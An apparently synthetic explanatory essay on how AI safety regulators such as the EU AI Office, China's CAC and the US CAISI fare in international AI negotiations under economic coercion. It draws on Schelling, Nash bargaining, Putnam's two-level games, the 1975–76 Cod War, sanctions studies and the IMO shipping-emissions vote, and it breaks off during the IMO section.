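# The influence of safety regulators in international AI negotiations under coercion

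## Safety regulators, influence and coercion: what the words mean

A safety regulator is a public body tasked with limiting the dangers of a technology. Some write rules and punish companies that break them; others test products or inspect sites. Artificial intelligence (AI) now has its own regulators, and governments have begun to negotiate over it. These talks usually take place while the same governments are threatening each other with tariffs, restricting exports of chips and minerals, and, in some disputes, threatening force. Can safety regulators still influence what governments agree to under such pressure, and if so, how, given that they command no army and set no tariffs?

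On Sunday 20 September 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, appeared together in New York after talks with China's Vice-Premier, He Lifeng. Washington had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky (2026), *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Greer also talked about which goods might qualify for lower tariffs. The administration had postponed announcing another round of US tariffs until after that week's summit between the US and Chinese presidents, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

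Neither man runs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models for the US government. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quoted a senior official as saying that Bessent had the job because he and Greer "are the point guys on China". Bessent himself had said of the talks in May that they were possible "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Neither explanation mentions knowledge of the models.

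### Four kinds of safety regulator

Regulators differ in their powers, and so in what they could lose under a threat. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It can demand documents from them, and the Commission can fine them. China's counterpart is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the analyst Matt Sheehan describes it as the lead author and enforcer of the country's binding AI rules, with a system of compulsory registration and testing before release. The CAC has mostly focused on political content, but in the past two years or so it has also turned to cyberattacks and loss of human control.

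CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute have no such powers. They are evaluation bodies that test models but cannot order a company to do anything. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes CAISI as "not a licensing body", and all of CAISI's arrangements with the leading laboratories are voluntary. CAISI's standing is modest even within the United States. A presidential order of June 2026 set up early government access to the most capable models. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the order put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, got a consultative role.

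A treaty can also create a regulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites in countries that have accepted its inspections and reports its findings to a board of member governments. It depends on the inspected country to let inspectors in and on other countries to act on the report.

The last group is easy to overlook because its members look like diplomats. When a technical agency such as the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, writes safety or pollution rules, each country sends a delegation, often with officials from its transport ministry or coast guard. These officials may know more about ship engines than anyone in their foreign ministry, but they vote as their government instructs. That government is their principal, meaning that they act on its behalf and it can overrule them.

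AI regulators have far less money than the companies they oversee. Chatham House, the London think tank, compares the €1 billion that the EU allocated to implementing and enforcing the AI Act, and the £100 million that Britain gave its AI institute for two years, with industry estimates that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. Most regulators cannot afford the computing power to test frontier models independently, so they rely on what developers report or choose to show them. Legal power at home also doesn't guarantee a place in international negotiations. The EU has the most comprehensive AI rules but had no part in the September summit. An opinion article in The Brussels Times drew a clear, pessimistic conclusion from this, that "rules without leverage are not governance", though one summit is not enough to support so strong a claim.

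### What counts as coercion

Coercion means getting another party to act by threatening to harm it if it does not. Soldiers tend to dislike the word, which according to *Coercion Theory* (2020) reminds them of blackmail. In the study of bargaining, the word is morally neutral.

The standard account of coercion comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*. "The power to hurt is bargaining power", he wrote, but only under certain conditions. The target has to expect the harm, know what behaviour will bring it on, and have some assurance that giving in will spare it. The two sides' interests also cannot be wholly opposed, because the target must be better off meeting the demand than suffering the harm.

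Schelling puts this in words. For a target that weighs expected costs, it comes to a simple inequality. The target gives in when

c < (p − q) × h

where c is what compliance costs it, h is the harm, p is the chance that the harm follows a refusal, and q is the chance that it follows anyway. Take a tariff that would cost a country $10 billion, with a 60% chance of arriving if the country refuses and a 10% chance if it complies. The threat is then worth $5 billion. A government will drop a safety rule that it values at $4 billion and keep one that it values at $6 billion. If p and q are equal the threat is worthless, however terrible the harm, because compliance changes nothing. The term that matters most for a regulator is c, and it is the government's valuation of the rule that counts there, whatever the regulator thinks the rule is worth.

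Unlike coercion, brute force lets a state take or destroy what it wants without needing a decision from the other side. Bombing a nuclear plant to get rid of it is brute force, while threatening to bomb it unless inspectors are allowed in is coercion. The two often mix because, as Schelling observed, governments frequently make a threat believable by carrying out part of it. Kiener's *Coercion* uses the word more broadly, for both force and threats. The narrower sense suits the study of negotiations because only a threat leaves the target something to decide.

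Whether an export control is coercive depends on its purpose. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips on 16 November 2026, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. If the aim is to deny China the chips whatever Beijing does, the measure is denial, which is similar to brute force. If Washington offered to lift it in return for China's signature, it would be coercive. Greer said in September that export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, which suggests denial, although negotiators do not always disclose what they are trading.

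Ordinary hard bargaining also involves threats, mainly the threat to walk away, which would leave the other party where it would have been without a deal. A coercer threatens to leave the other party worse off than that. An offer adds to the other party's options and takes nothing away if that party declines.

All of this assumes that everyone knows the target's starting point, and often nobody does. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under a US licence. Suppose Washington said that it would stop issuing licences unless Beijing let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories. That could be a threat or an offer to keep selling on a new condition, depending on whether China's starting point included continued access to the chips.

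Philosophers have worked on this puzzle since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". Nozick compared a proposal with the "normal or natural or expected" course of events, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains why this phrase allows two different tests. The first compares the proposal with what was going to happen. Chip sales were going to continue, so the proposal is a threat. The second compares it with what ought to happen, so if China has no right to American chips, the proposal is an offer. Nozick's own example shows why prediction alone is not enough. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. Under the first test this is an offer, which is absurd. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the usual starting point today, therefore asks whether the proposer would leave the other party worse off than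 it ought to be, and whether that party has any reasonable choice except to give in.

Wertheimer built his test on court cases, where a judge can say what people owe each other. States often dispute what they owe each other, and a threatened government responds to the loss it foresees whether or not it had a right to the benefit. For states, then, it is better to judge a threat against what the recipient expected than against what it was owed. Threatening to withdraw a benefit is coercion when the recipient had good reason to expect the benefit to continue and the new demand falls outside the terms on which it received the benefit. A power company that cuts off a customer for not paying does not coerce the customer, because payment was a condition of supply from the start. Threatening to cut a region's existing road funds unless it passes an unrelated law would be coercion, but declining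 to give it new funds would not.

The other repair addresses the slave owner case. A state that imposes a harm to gain leverage cannot later count relief from that harm as a gift. Both the United States and China are in this position. The United States raised tariffs, China responded with export controls on rare earths, and a truce that runs to 10 January 2027 is holding back part of the damage. If either side let the truce lapse to win a concession on AI, that would be coercion. The H200 case is still borderline, because the United States has reversed its policy on the chip so often that China has little reason to expect further sales.

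Nozick held that coercion occurs only if the target gives in, and most later writers agree. On this view, a threat that fails is attempted coercion. Failed threats still belong in any study of bargaining, because leaving them out would make threats look more effective than they are.

### Influence, and why a seat does not prove it

Influence is the difference a participant makes to an outcome, compared with what would have happened without it. A regulator can make that difference at five points in a negotiation:

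- It can have a seat. The CAC was part of the Chinese delegation at the first US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024.
- It can set the agenda. Some participants at a meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise credited a UN scientific panel with extending the UN's discussion of AI from help for poorer countries to safety and security.
- It can shape the text, for instance by drafting the threshold above which one country must tell another about an AI incident.
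- It can affect the decision, as when a minister refuses to sign because of what the regulator's tests found.
- It can carry out the agreement. The US–China incident channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, the consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and they could work from existing safety institutes.

A seat at the talks is the easiest of these to observe and the weakest evidence of influence. The CAC had a seat in Geneva, with no visible effect. Months later in Lima, the two countries' presidents reached their only concrete understanding on AI that year, which was to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

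A regulator's absence from a meeting is also weak evidence that it lacked influence. *Раскрыты имена чиновников, сопровождавших Трампа на встрече с Си Цзиньпином*, a report in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, lists mostly foreign, finance, commerce and trade officials at the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and nobody from CAISI or the CAC. But the US Commerce Secretary, whose department contains CAISI, attended, as did Cai Qi, who chairs the Communist Party commission that the CAC serves. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). No part of the US government knows more about that subject than CAISI. Its staff may have put the item on the agenda, or the heads of AI companies may have, since they had been calling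 for common safety standards for weeks. Without knowing who did, nobody can say how much influence CAISI had.

Influence is hard to establish because it is defined by comparison with a negotiation that never took place. Schelling, for example, later claimed that his theories had never directly influenced US Cold War policy. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* argues that his ideas on bargaining and coercion did inform that policy, if sometimes subtly, but concedes that influence is hard to prove and that policymakers rarely give credit to others. A regulator may also get what it wanted by luck, only because its minister wanted the same thing. Or it may water down a proposal before anyone makes a threat, so that the record shows no defeat. The best available substitute is to compare an early draft with the final text, or the same forum before and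 after a threat. Cases in which the regulator and its government wanted different things are better evidence than cases in which they agreed.

### Where governments negotiate over AI

As of December 2026, governments have no single forum for settling the rules for AI. The United States and China have their own dialogue, which their presidents agreed to in May after what *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (aisafetychina) calls a two-year freeze. The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories concerned with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. National evaluation bodies have an international network, and diplomats discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

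China is building its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, Xi took up the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The organisation will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai, and it focuses on open-source models and developing countries. The ministries that Tanner and colleagues list as organisers of the conference cover diplomacy, economic planning, industry, education and science. The list does not include the CAC, which enforces China's AI rules.

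The UN forum is the widest. All 193 member states could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as could companies, researchers and civil society. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others ranked safety first. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office. The head of a regulator spoke for the EU: Roberto Viola, who runs the Commission department that houses the AI Office. The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI presented its first report to the meeting. Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, and the dialogue has a mandate for one more session, in New York in May 2027.

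## What gives bargaining power to a negotiator without force

A government in any of these forums can refuse to sign. The terms it can get depend largely on what would happen to it and to the other side if it refused. The mathematician John Nash turned this idea into a formula in 1950, and that formula is still the usual starting point for studying threats.

### How a threat changes the split

Suppose that two sides can share a gain worth S if they agree. If the talks fail, side 1 ends up with d1 and side 2 with d2. These two payoffs are the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two sides' improvements over the disagreement point as large as possible. If side 1 gets x, that product is

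(x − d1) × (S − x − d2)

and it is largest when the two factors are equal, which gives

x = (S + d1 − d2) / 2

Under Nash's bargaining rule, each side gets what it would have had without a deal, plus half of the extra value the deal creates. Nash showed that only this rule meets four conditions: the sides leave nothing unclaimed, two sides in identical positions get the same, the units in which each side measures its payoff don't affect the result, and removing options that nobody would have chosen changes nothing.

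Suppose two sides are negotiating over a gain of 100, and each would get 20 if the talks failed. If they split the remaining 60 equally, each gets 50. Now side 2 threatens a tariff that, if the talks failed, would reduce side 1's payoff by 30 and its own by 10. The disagreement payoffs fall to −10 and 10, and the split moves to 40 for side 1 and 60 for side 2. Side 2 gains 10 from the threat without imposing the tariff.

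The side making a threat gains half the difference between what carrying it out would cost the target and what it would cost the sender. A tariff that cost both sides the same, say 30 each, would not change the split, however much damage it did. One that cost the sender more than the target would shift the split in the target's favour, so a sensible sender would not threaten it. A small country can therefore gain by threatening a large one if the large one would lose more from that particular dispute.

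The threat's effect shrinks in proportion to the doubt that it will be carried out. If both sides think there is a 40% chance that the tariff would follow a refusal, its expected costs are 12 and 4, and the split moves by 4 points instead of 10. If there is also a 10% chance that side 2 would impose the tariff after getting its deal, the split moves by only 3 points.

Nash's first version took the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended it to cases in which each side chooses a threat before bargaining. The extension relies on the strong assumption that a side must carry out its threat if the talks fail, but nothing binds a government to do so. Once the talks have collapsed, imposing the tariff in the example would leave side 2 worse off by 10 and bring it nothing, so side 1 has some reason to think that side 2 will never impose it. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation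 of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) points out that this problem is much less serious when the same parties bargain repeatedly. The United States, China and the EU will be negotiating with each other for decades, and a government that backs down this year can expect the others to remember it.

Other assumptions in the model are harder to repair. There are only two sides, each knows the other's payoffs, and they always reach a deal if one exists. This rules out trade wars, which usually happen because the two sides disagree about who would suffer more or whether the threat is real. The model also assumes that each side has a single set of preferences, which is the most misleading assumption here because a regulator and its government often want different things.

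### Which clause the government gives up

In the example, side 1 has to give something up, and its government decides what. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coercer will accept any concession it values at 10, and that three such concessions are available.

| Concession | Cost to the government | Value to the coercer | Cost per point of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs on farm goods | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
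| Dropping a tax on foreign digital services | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Dropping safety tests for AI models before release | 3 | 10 | 0.3 |

The government drops the safety tests, even if the regulator believes, perhaps rightly, that they are worth 30 to the country. If the coercer valued their removal at only 1, the government would lose 3 points for each point the coercer gained, and it would offer the tests last. A clause is in danger when the government would lose little by giving it up, relative to what the coercer would gain.

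The political scientist Robert Putnam argues in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that when an agreement has concentrated costs or benefits, the people most affected can be expected to have special influence over whether their country accepts it. The benefits of safety rules are often not concentrated in this way. Farmers know what a tariff is worth to them and vote accordingly, but the people whom a safety test would save from an accident don't know who they are.

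A safety regulator can also be overruled within its own government even when nobody there is hostile to safety. In the negotiations on the law of the sea, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about seabed mining rights. The department with the greatest interest in an issue usually takes the most extreme position on it. If each department set the national position on its own subject, no other country could accept the resulting package, so the chief negotiator has to overrule some of them.

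A government's concessions can also invite further demands. When talks cover a single issue, the other side learns little from a government's statements about how much it cares, because the government would say the same thing whether or not they were true. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) uses a bargaining model to show that when talks include a second issue, negotiators learn what the other side would fight for and what it considers less important. A government that gives up safety tests to protect its farmers reveals that it cares more about the farmers, and the coercer can use that information when making its next demand.

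Issue linkage can also work in a regulator's favour. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan agreed to make new efforts to reach 7% growth, and the United States agreed to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. Other governments had demanded each of these policies, but Putnam found that a powerful minority in each country already wanted them and had been losing the argument. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant to the end. American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy occasionally invited foreign negotiators to press Washington harder.

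A safety regulator whose minister won't listen could gain from foreign pressure in the same way if the foreign government wants stricter rules. If it wants weaker rules, the pressure helps whichever ministry was already arguing against the regulator. How a regulator fares under coercion therefore depends partly on who its domestic allies and opponents were before the threat.

### Where power comes from when force is missing

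In Nash's formula, a party can increase its share by making a failure to agree less bad for itself or worse for the other side. Most political science writing on weak negotiators describes ways to do one or the other.

A negotiator without force gains bargaining power from having a good alternative to the deal. If side 1 in the example could get 40 without an agreement, instead of 20, its share would rise from 50 to 60. In 1952, Iceland extended its fishing limits, and British trawler owners and merchants shut Icelandic fish out of British ports. Britain was Iceland's largest market for fish, so the ban should have done serious harm. But the Soviet Union started buying the fish, and the United States, alarmed by this, bought some too and persuaded Spain and Italy to do the same. Britain recognised the new limits in 1956. An alternative only helps, however, if it is real and the coercer can't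 take it away, for example by frightening off the second buyer.

A regulator with legal powers can keep applying its own law if there is no international agreement, which can be a comfortable position. An evaluation body that tests models with the companies' permission is in a weaker position, because the companies may withdraw that permission if the talks go badly.

The second source of bargaining power is the other side's dependence. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that when two countries depend on each other, the one that depends less has the power. They called a country sensitive to a cut in supply if it suffers at first, and vulnerable if it would still suffer after doing everything it could to adjust. Two countries might import the same share of their rare earths from China and feel the same shock when deliveries stop. If one of them can reopen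 a mine within a year and the other has no deposits, only the second is vulnerable, and China has more lasting leverage over it.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) argues that global networks for payments, data and components tend to grow around a few hubs, and that a state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. The state needs legal authority over the companies that run the hub and agencies able to use that authority; having the hub on its territory is not enough. American controls on AI chips work this way. A regulator's power to keep products out of a large market could, in principle, work the same way, which makes market size another source of leverage. But trade and security officials, rather than regulators, usually decide when to use a hub as a weapon.

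A country that is weak overall can still be strong on the issue being negotiated. In *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988), a study of how weak countries bargain with strong ones, William Habeeb called this issue-specific power and divided it into three parts. The first is alternatives, as described above. The second is commitment, or how much a side wants or needs its preferred result. The third is control, the degree to which a side can bring about that result whatever the other side does.

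Commitment to a result strengthens a negotiator who can accept failed talks, because a committed government will endure more harm to get what it wants. But a government that badly needs an agreement will concede more to get one. Issue-specific power also lasts only as long as the issue stays separate. Once the stronger country ties the issue to tariffs or defence, that country's overall strength counts again. A regulator's bargaining power therefore depends largely on whether its government can keep the technical talks apart from other issues, which the coercer has good reason to prevent.

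### Tied hands, vetoes and coalitions

Schelling's account of coercion stresses the power to hurt, but he also saw that weakness at home can help a negotiator abroad. If the negotiator visibly cannot concede, the other side must either concede or go without a deal. Putnam developed this idea into the theory of two-level games, in which each leader bargains with foreign governments and with people at home at the same time. His main concept is the win-set, the set of all agreements that people at home would accept.

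A negotiator can gain bargaining power from a constraint at home, as long as the constraint leaves room for a deal. Suppose that two governments are dividing 100 points, and each parliament will accept any deal that gives its country at least 30. Side 1 could end up with anything from 30 to 70. If side 1's parliament insists on at least 55, the range narrows to between 55 and 70, all of it better for side 1 than an even split. If the parliament insists on 75, no deal can satisfy both parliaments and the talks fail. The US Secretary of State used a constraint of this kind during the talks on the Panama Canal, repeatedly warning the Panamanians that any treaty would need the support of 67 senators.

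Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision that an agreement needs in order to take effect, not only a parliamentary vote. If a government promises its creditors austerity and the labour unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed. By the same reasoning, a regulator whose staff would have to carry out an AI agreement has some influence over whether the agreement can work, even if it has no part in the talks. If the law obliges the regulator to test every model and only parliament can change that law, the government can truthfully tell the other side that it cannot agree to skip the tests. This argument is not credible if a minister can waive them.

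Coercion such as a tariff threat can weaken the domestic constraint that a negotiator with tied hands relies on. The less a failed negotiation would harm people at home, the fewer agreements they will accept, and the threat increases that harm. Exporters who had no opinion about AI testing form one, and parliament comes to tolerate agreements it would have rejected a few months earlier.

Leaders also use the tactic less often than the theory suggests. *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collects eleven studies of real negotiations, on subjects ranging from nuclear missiles to semiconductors. Peter Evans concluded from them that leaders seldom tried to tie their own hands, and that it seldom worked when they did. One likely reason is that foreign governments can often tell from their embassies and the newspapers whether a constraint is real. Leaders also like to keep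 their options open, and *Untied Hands* (Reiter, 2025) finds the same preference in decisions about war. During the Cold War, both the American and the Soviet alliance treaties contained wording that let a signatory stay out of an ally's war without breaking the treaty. Reiter's evidence concerns threats to fight, where a mistake could be catastrophic, and leaders may be less careful with tariffs. Still, a constraint that already exists, such as a statute or a coalition partner, probably gives a negotiator more bargaining power than one a leader invents for the occasion.

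A veto is a constraint written into the rules. Under the US Constitution, 34 of the 100 senators can block a treaty. In a forum that decides by consensus, any member, however small, can block a text. But vetoes protect the status quo. A country with strict AI rules could use one to stop an agreement that would weaken them. Where no binding rules exist, as in most international discussions of AI, a veto in practice helps whoever wants none.

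Vetoes can also make other countries reluctant to negotiate at all. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiators meant to keep their promise but could not. Congress responded in 1974 by guaranteeing a single yes-or-no vote on trade agreements, which reassured foreign governments and made it harder for members of Congress to strike individual clauses. A regulator that relies on a procedural veto has to expect its own government to look for ways around the veto.

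Weak countries can also negotiate as a group, but grouping alone achieves little. Suppose that a tariff costs its target 30 and the sender 10, and that the sender gains half the difference, 10, in the bargain. If the sender threatens four such countries that negotiate as one, the costs might become 120 and 40. The sender then gains 40, or 10 from each country, as before. The coalition helps only if replacing four suppliers at once is more than four times as hard as replacing one. If the sender's cost rises to 100 instead of 40, it gains 10 in total, or 2.5 from each country.

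The sender's obvious reply to a coalition is to offer one member an exemption. The first member to accept does well and leaves the others with less protection. Members therefore need a reason to stay, such as a common law or a shared market. Regulators often know their foreign counterparts well and can help form a common position, but they can't promise that their governments will keep to it when exemptions are offered.

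### The Cod War of 1975–76

Iceland's last fishing dispute with Britain is the standard example of a weak country beating a strong one, and nearly every source of power just described played a part in it. In October 1975, Iceland extended its exclusive fishing zone from 50 to 200 nautical miles. An agreement that let British trawlers fish within the 50-mile line expired in November. The two governments failed to replace it, and Britain sent the Royal Navy to protect the trawlers.

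The British Navy used 22 frigates over the following months, a few at a time. Iceland had no navy, only a coastguard with four patrol ships and two armed trawlers. The ships rammed each other 55 times. In June 1976 Britain gave way and accepted that it needed Iceland's permission to fish inside the 200-mile zone. A small British fleet could catch 30,000 tons over six months, after which Britain had no further right to fish in those waters, ending more than 500 years of British fishing there.

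Iceland controlled the fishing grounds with a simple wire cutter that its coastguard had first used in 1972. A patrol ship towed the cutter across a trawler's path and sliced through the wires that held the net. A British frigate could block or ram the patrol ship, but it could not guarantee a trawler an undisturbed day's fishing. Britain had the guns to sink the entire coastguard but never came close to using them that way against a NATO ally, so most of its military advantage was useless.

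The Icelandic government also had little room to make concessions. In January 1976, the prime minister, Geir Hallgrímsson, went to London and promised to try to win his government's support for a two-year deal that would have allowed Britain 55,000 tons of cod and 10,000 tons of other fish. The ministers of the Progressive Party, his coalition partner, rejected it. *Why Did the Cod Wars Occur and Why Did Iceland Win Them?* (Steinsson, 2015), a thesis that tests four theories on these disputes, attributes the outcome mainly to stronger domestic pressure on Iceland's leaders than on Britain's. As the dispute began to endanger security in the North Atlantic, British leaders could make concessions that were politically impossible for Icelandic leaders. This constraint strengthened Iceland's bargaining position because its leaders did not have to fake it.

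Iceland's NATO membership also gave it bargaining power. It hosted an American base at Keflavik, which helped the alliance track Soviet submarines entering the Atlantic. Iceland hinted that it might leave the alliance, and the base's future came into question. Carrying out this threat would have been expensive for Iceland. *How Should the US Treat Greenland?*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the base often accounted for nearly 10% of Iceland's national income and 20% of its foreign currency. When an earlier Icelandic government threatened to expel the American forces in 1973, about one Icelander in four signed a petition to keep the base.

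By Nash's formula, Iceland's threat looks like a poor one against Britain, especially since British leaders doubted that Iceland mattered much. In early 1976, Harold Wilson and James Callaghan told the West German chancellor that Iceland was less important to NATO than their allies claimed. The allies disagreed, and the threat worked mostly by frightening them. West Germany, Norway and NATO's secretary general all tried to settle the dispute, and in May the United States finally pressed Britain to give in.

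The law was also changing, as a UN conference moved towards a general right to a 200-mile zone. Britain had already claimed the oil under the seabed out to that distance and expected to claim the fish as well, so by holding out it was defending a principle that it was about to abandon.

The shift in the law of the sea is the most likely reason Britain gave up almost everything in 1976. The previous round, in 1972–73, offers a rough comparison. Iceland had the net cutters then too, and it came closer to leaving NATO than it did in 1976. Yet the agreement of November 1973 allowed Britain 130,000 tons a year for two years and left it free to deny that the 50-mile zone was lawful. Control of the fishing grounds and the threat to NATO were evidently enough to make Britain negotiate. Two rounds of one dispute can't settle the matter, and other things had changed as well. Wilson's government, unlike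 its predecessor, accepted that overfishing endangered the cod.

A safety regulator could have used only some of Iceland's tactics. Threatening to leave a military alliance is a decision for a cabinet. So, in effect, was refusing the January deal, since the Progressives had votes in the government. The coastguard's use of net cutters is closer to what a regulator can do. The coastguard was enforcing Icelandic fishing rules in waters that Iceland claimed, much as a regulator with legal powers can stop a product from being sold at home. An evaluation body has no comparable power. Even the coastguard was acting on ministers' orders. While Hallgrímsson was negotiating in London, news arrived that a patrol ship had cut another trawler's wires on the instructions of the justice minister, a member of the Progressive Party.

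Iceland's Marine Research Institute was in a position more like an evaluation body's. During the talks of autumn 1975, it reported that the fish stocks were in serious trouble, and scientific advisers from both countries examined the report together and agreed. This surprised the chief British negotiator, Roy Hattersley, who answered that the issue needed a political solution. The talks on the size of the British catch made no progress. The emerging law gave technical officials more scope, because they can work on the rules of an international conference for years before a crisis makes those rules valuable. That influence is slow and would have been no use to Iceland in 1952.

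### How often economic threats succeed

The best-known attempt to measure how often economic sanctions succeed is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, who were joined by Barbara Oegg for the third edition in 2007. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 on two things, how far the side imposing sanctions got what it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed to that result. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Of 204 episodes since the First World War, 70 (34%) were successes.

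The success rate varied with the sender's goal. When the sender wanted a modest change of policy, it succeeded in 22 of 43 episodes, just over half. When it wanted to stop a military adventure, it succeeded in 4 of 19. Weakening a testing requirement or delaying a rule would normally count as a modest change, so the demands a safety regulator is most likely to face are the kind that economic pressure most often achieves.

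In "Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work" (1997), Robert Pape reviewed the 40 sanctions successes that Hufbauer and his co-authors had claimed in their earlier set of 115 cases. He accepted only 5, or about 4% of the set. Of the other 35, he argued, 18 were decided by force or the threat of force, in 8 the target never made the concession, 6 were not sanctions cases by his definition, and 3 were impossible to judge.

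Much of the gap comes from definitions. Pape wanted to know whether sanctions could replace military force in serious political conflicts, so he excluded ordinary trade disputes. A threat to raise tariffs unless a country relaxes its rules for foreign technology companies resembles the disputes he excluded. His 4% figure is therefore poor evidence that a regulator is safe from tariff threats, although it is a good reason not to expect sanctions to stop a war.

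Both counts also rely mainly on sanctions that governments actually imposed, so they tend to leave out the targets that gave in to a threat alone. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with sanctions. Forty give in at once. The governments drop the matter with 20 others and impose sanctions on the remaining 40, of which 12 eventually yield. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 30%, although 52% of the threats succeeded.

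Daniel Drezner tested this suspicion in "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003). He found that many episodes did end at the threat stage, and that targets conceded more in those than in episodes where sanctions followed. A larger dataset, TIES, now covers threats as well as sanctions. Its expanded version, which Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi described in 2014, contains 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005, including disputes over trade practices and environmental policy. It distinguishes full or partial surrender by the target from a negotiated settlement, a stalemate and a retreat by the sender. The success rate depends heavily on whether settlements count as successes. From a regulator's point of view, they often are successes for the sender, because the target may have given up the safety clause to settle.

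Adding the threats doesn't remove every bias. Governments choose whom to threaten, and if they pick targets that they expect to yield, even a complete list of threats will overstate how well a threat would work on a country chosen at random. The record may also miss private warnings, and it will miss rules that officials quietly softened because they could guess how Washington or Beijing would respond. The figures are good enough to reject the view that economic threats nearly always fail, but they don't give the probability that the next one will work.

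Drezner's earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is a better guide to who is likely to yield. A government that expects more conflict with the country imposing sanctions fears that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute, so it resists even when the sanctions do it serious harm. A friendly government worries less about this and concedes more. Governments are therefore most willing to impose sanctions on rivals, who concede the least. If the argument holds for AI, American tariff threats should win more concessions from Brussels, London or Tokyo than from Beijing, and the safety regulators of American allies have the most to fear from Washington.

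## Economic threats in a technical forum: the shipping emissions vote

Negotiations at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body for shipping, are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how threats affect a technical negotiation. In April 2025, IMO members approved draft climate rules for ships. The United States then threatened countries that supported the rules, and in October, at a meeting called to adopt the same text, members voted to postpone adoption by a year. On 4 December 2026, they postponed it again, to October 2027.

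### The framework and the voting rules

The draft rules, known as the Net-Zero Framework, cover ships above 5,000 gross tonnes. They set two limits on the greenhouse gases a ship's fuel may produce per unit of energy, and both tighten over time. In 2028 the easier limit is 4% below the level of ordinary fuel and the harder one is 17% below (Gabbatiss, *Q&A*, 2025). A shipowner would pay $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier limit, or cover it with credits from cleaner ships, and would pay $100 for each tonne between the two limits. A ship that burned ordinary fuel and emitted 100,000 tonnes in 2028 would owe roughly $2.8 million, or about $28 a tonne. The money would go into a fund to reward the cleanest ships and help poorer countries adapt. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the fund to collect $11–12 billion a year at first.

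To amend its pollution treaty, MARPOL, the IMO first has a committee approve and circulate a text. A later session then adopts it. Adoption needs two-thirds of the treaty parties present and voting, under the article reproduced in Acts Online's *Article 16 Amendments*. The amendment then goes through a procedure called tacit acceptance. In the standard wording of an IMO resolution, it takes effect unless a third of the parties, or parties whose fleets make up half of the world's tonnage, object by a set date.

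The tonnage rule gives unusual weight to small countries that register foreign-owned ships. The Marshall Islands has the world's third-largest ship registry (Subramanian, 2025, *The United States Is Trying to Sink Global Shipping’s Climate Pact*), and registration fees are a major source of its government's revenue. A coercer who can change the positions of a few such countries can endanger a rule that most governments want.

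### From approval to adjournment

Even the April session involved threats. The United States withdrew its delegation midway and sent the other governments a letter warning of "reciprocal measures" to offset any fees on American ships, as Schonhardt reported in *Trump tries to sink shipping talks with new climate attack* (2025). Saudi Arabia then forced a vote, and the committee approved the text by 63 to 16, with 25 abstentions. The EU, China, India and Brazil voted in favour, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates voted against. Pacific island states were among those that abstained, because they thought the rules were too weak.

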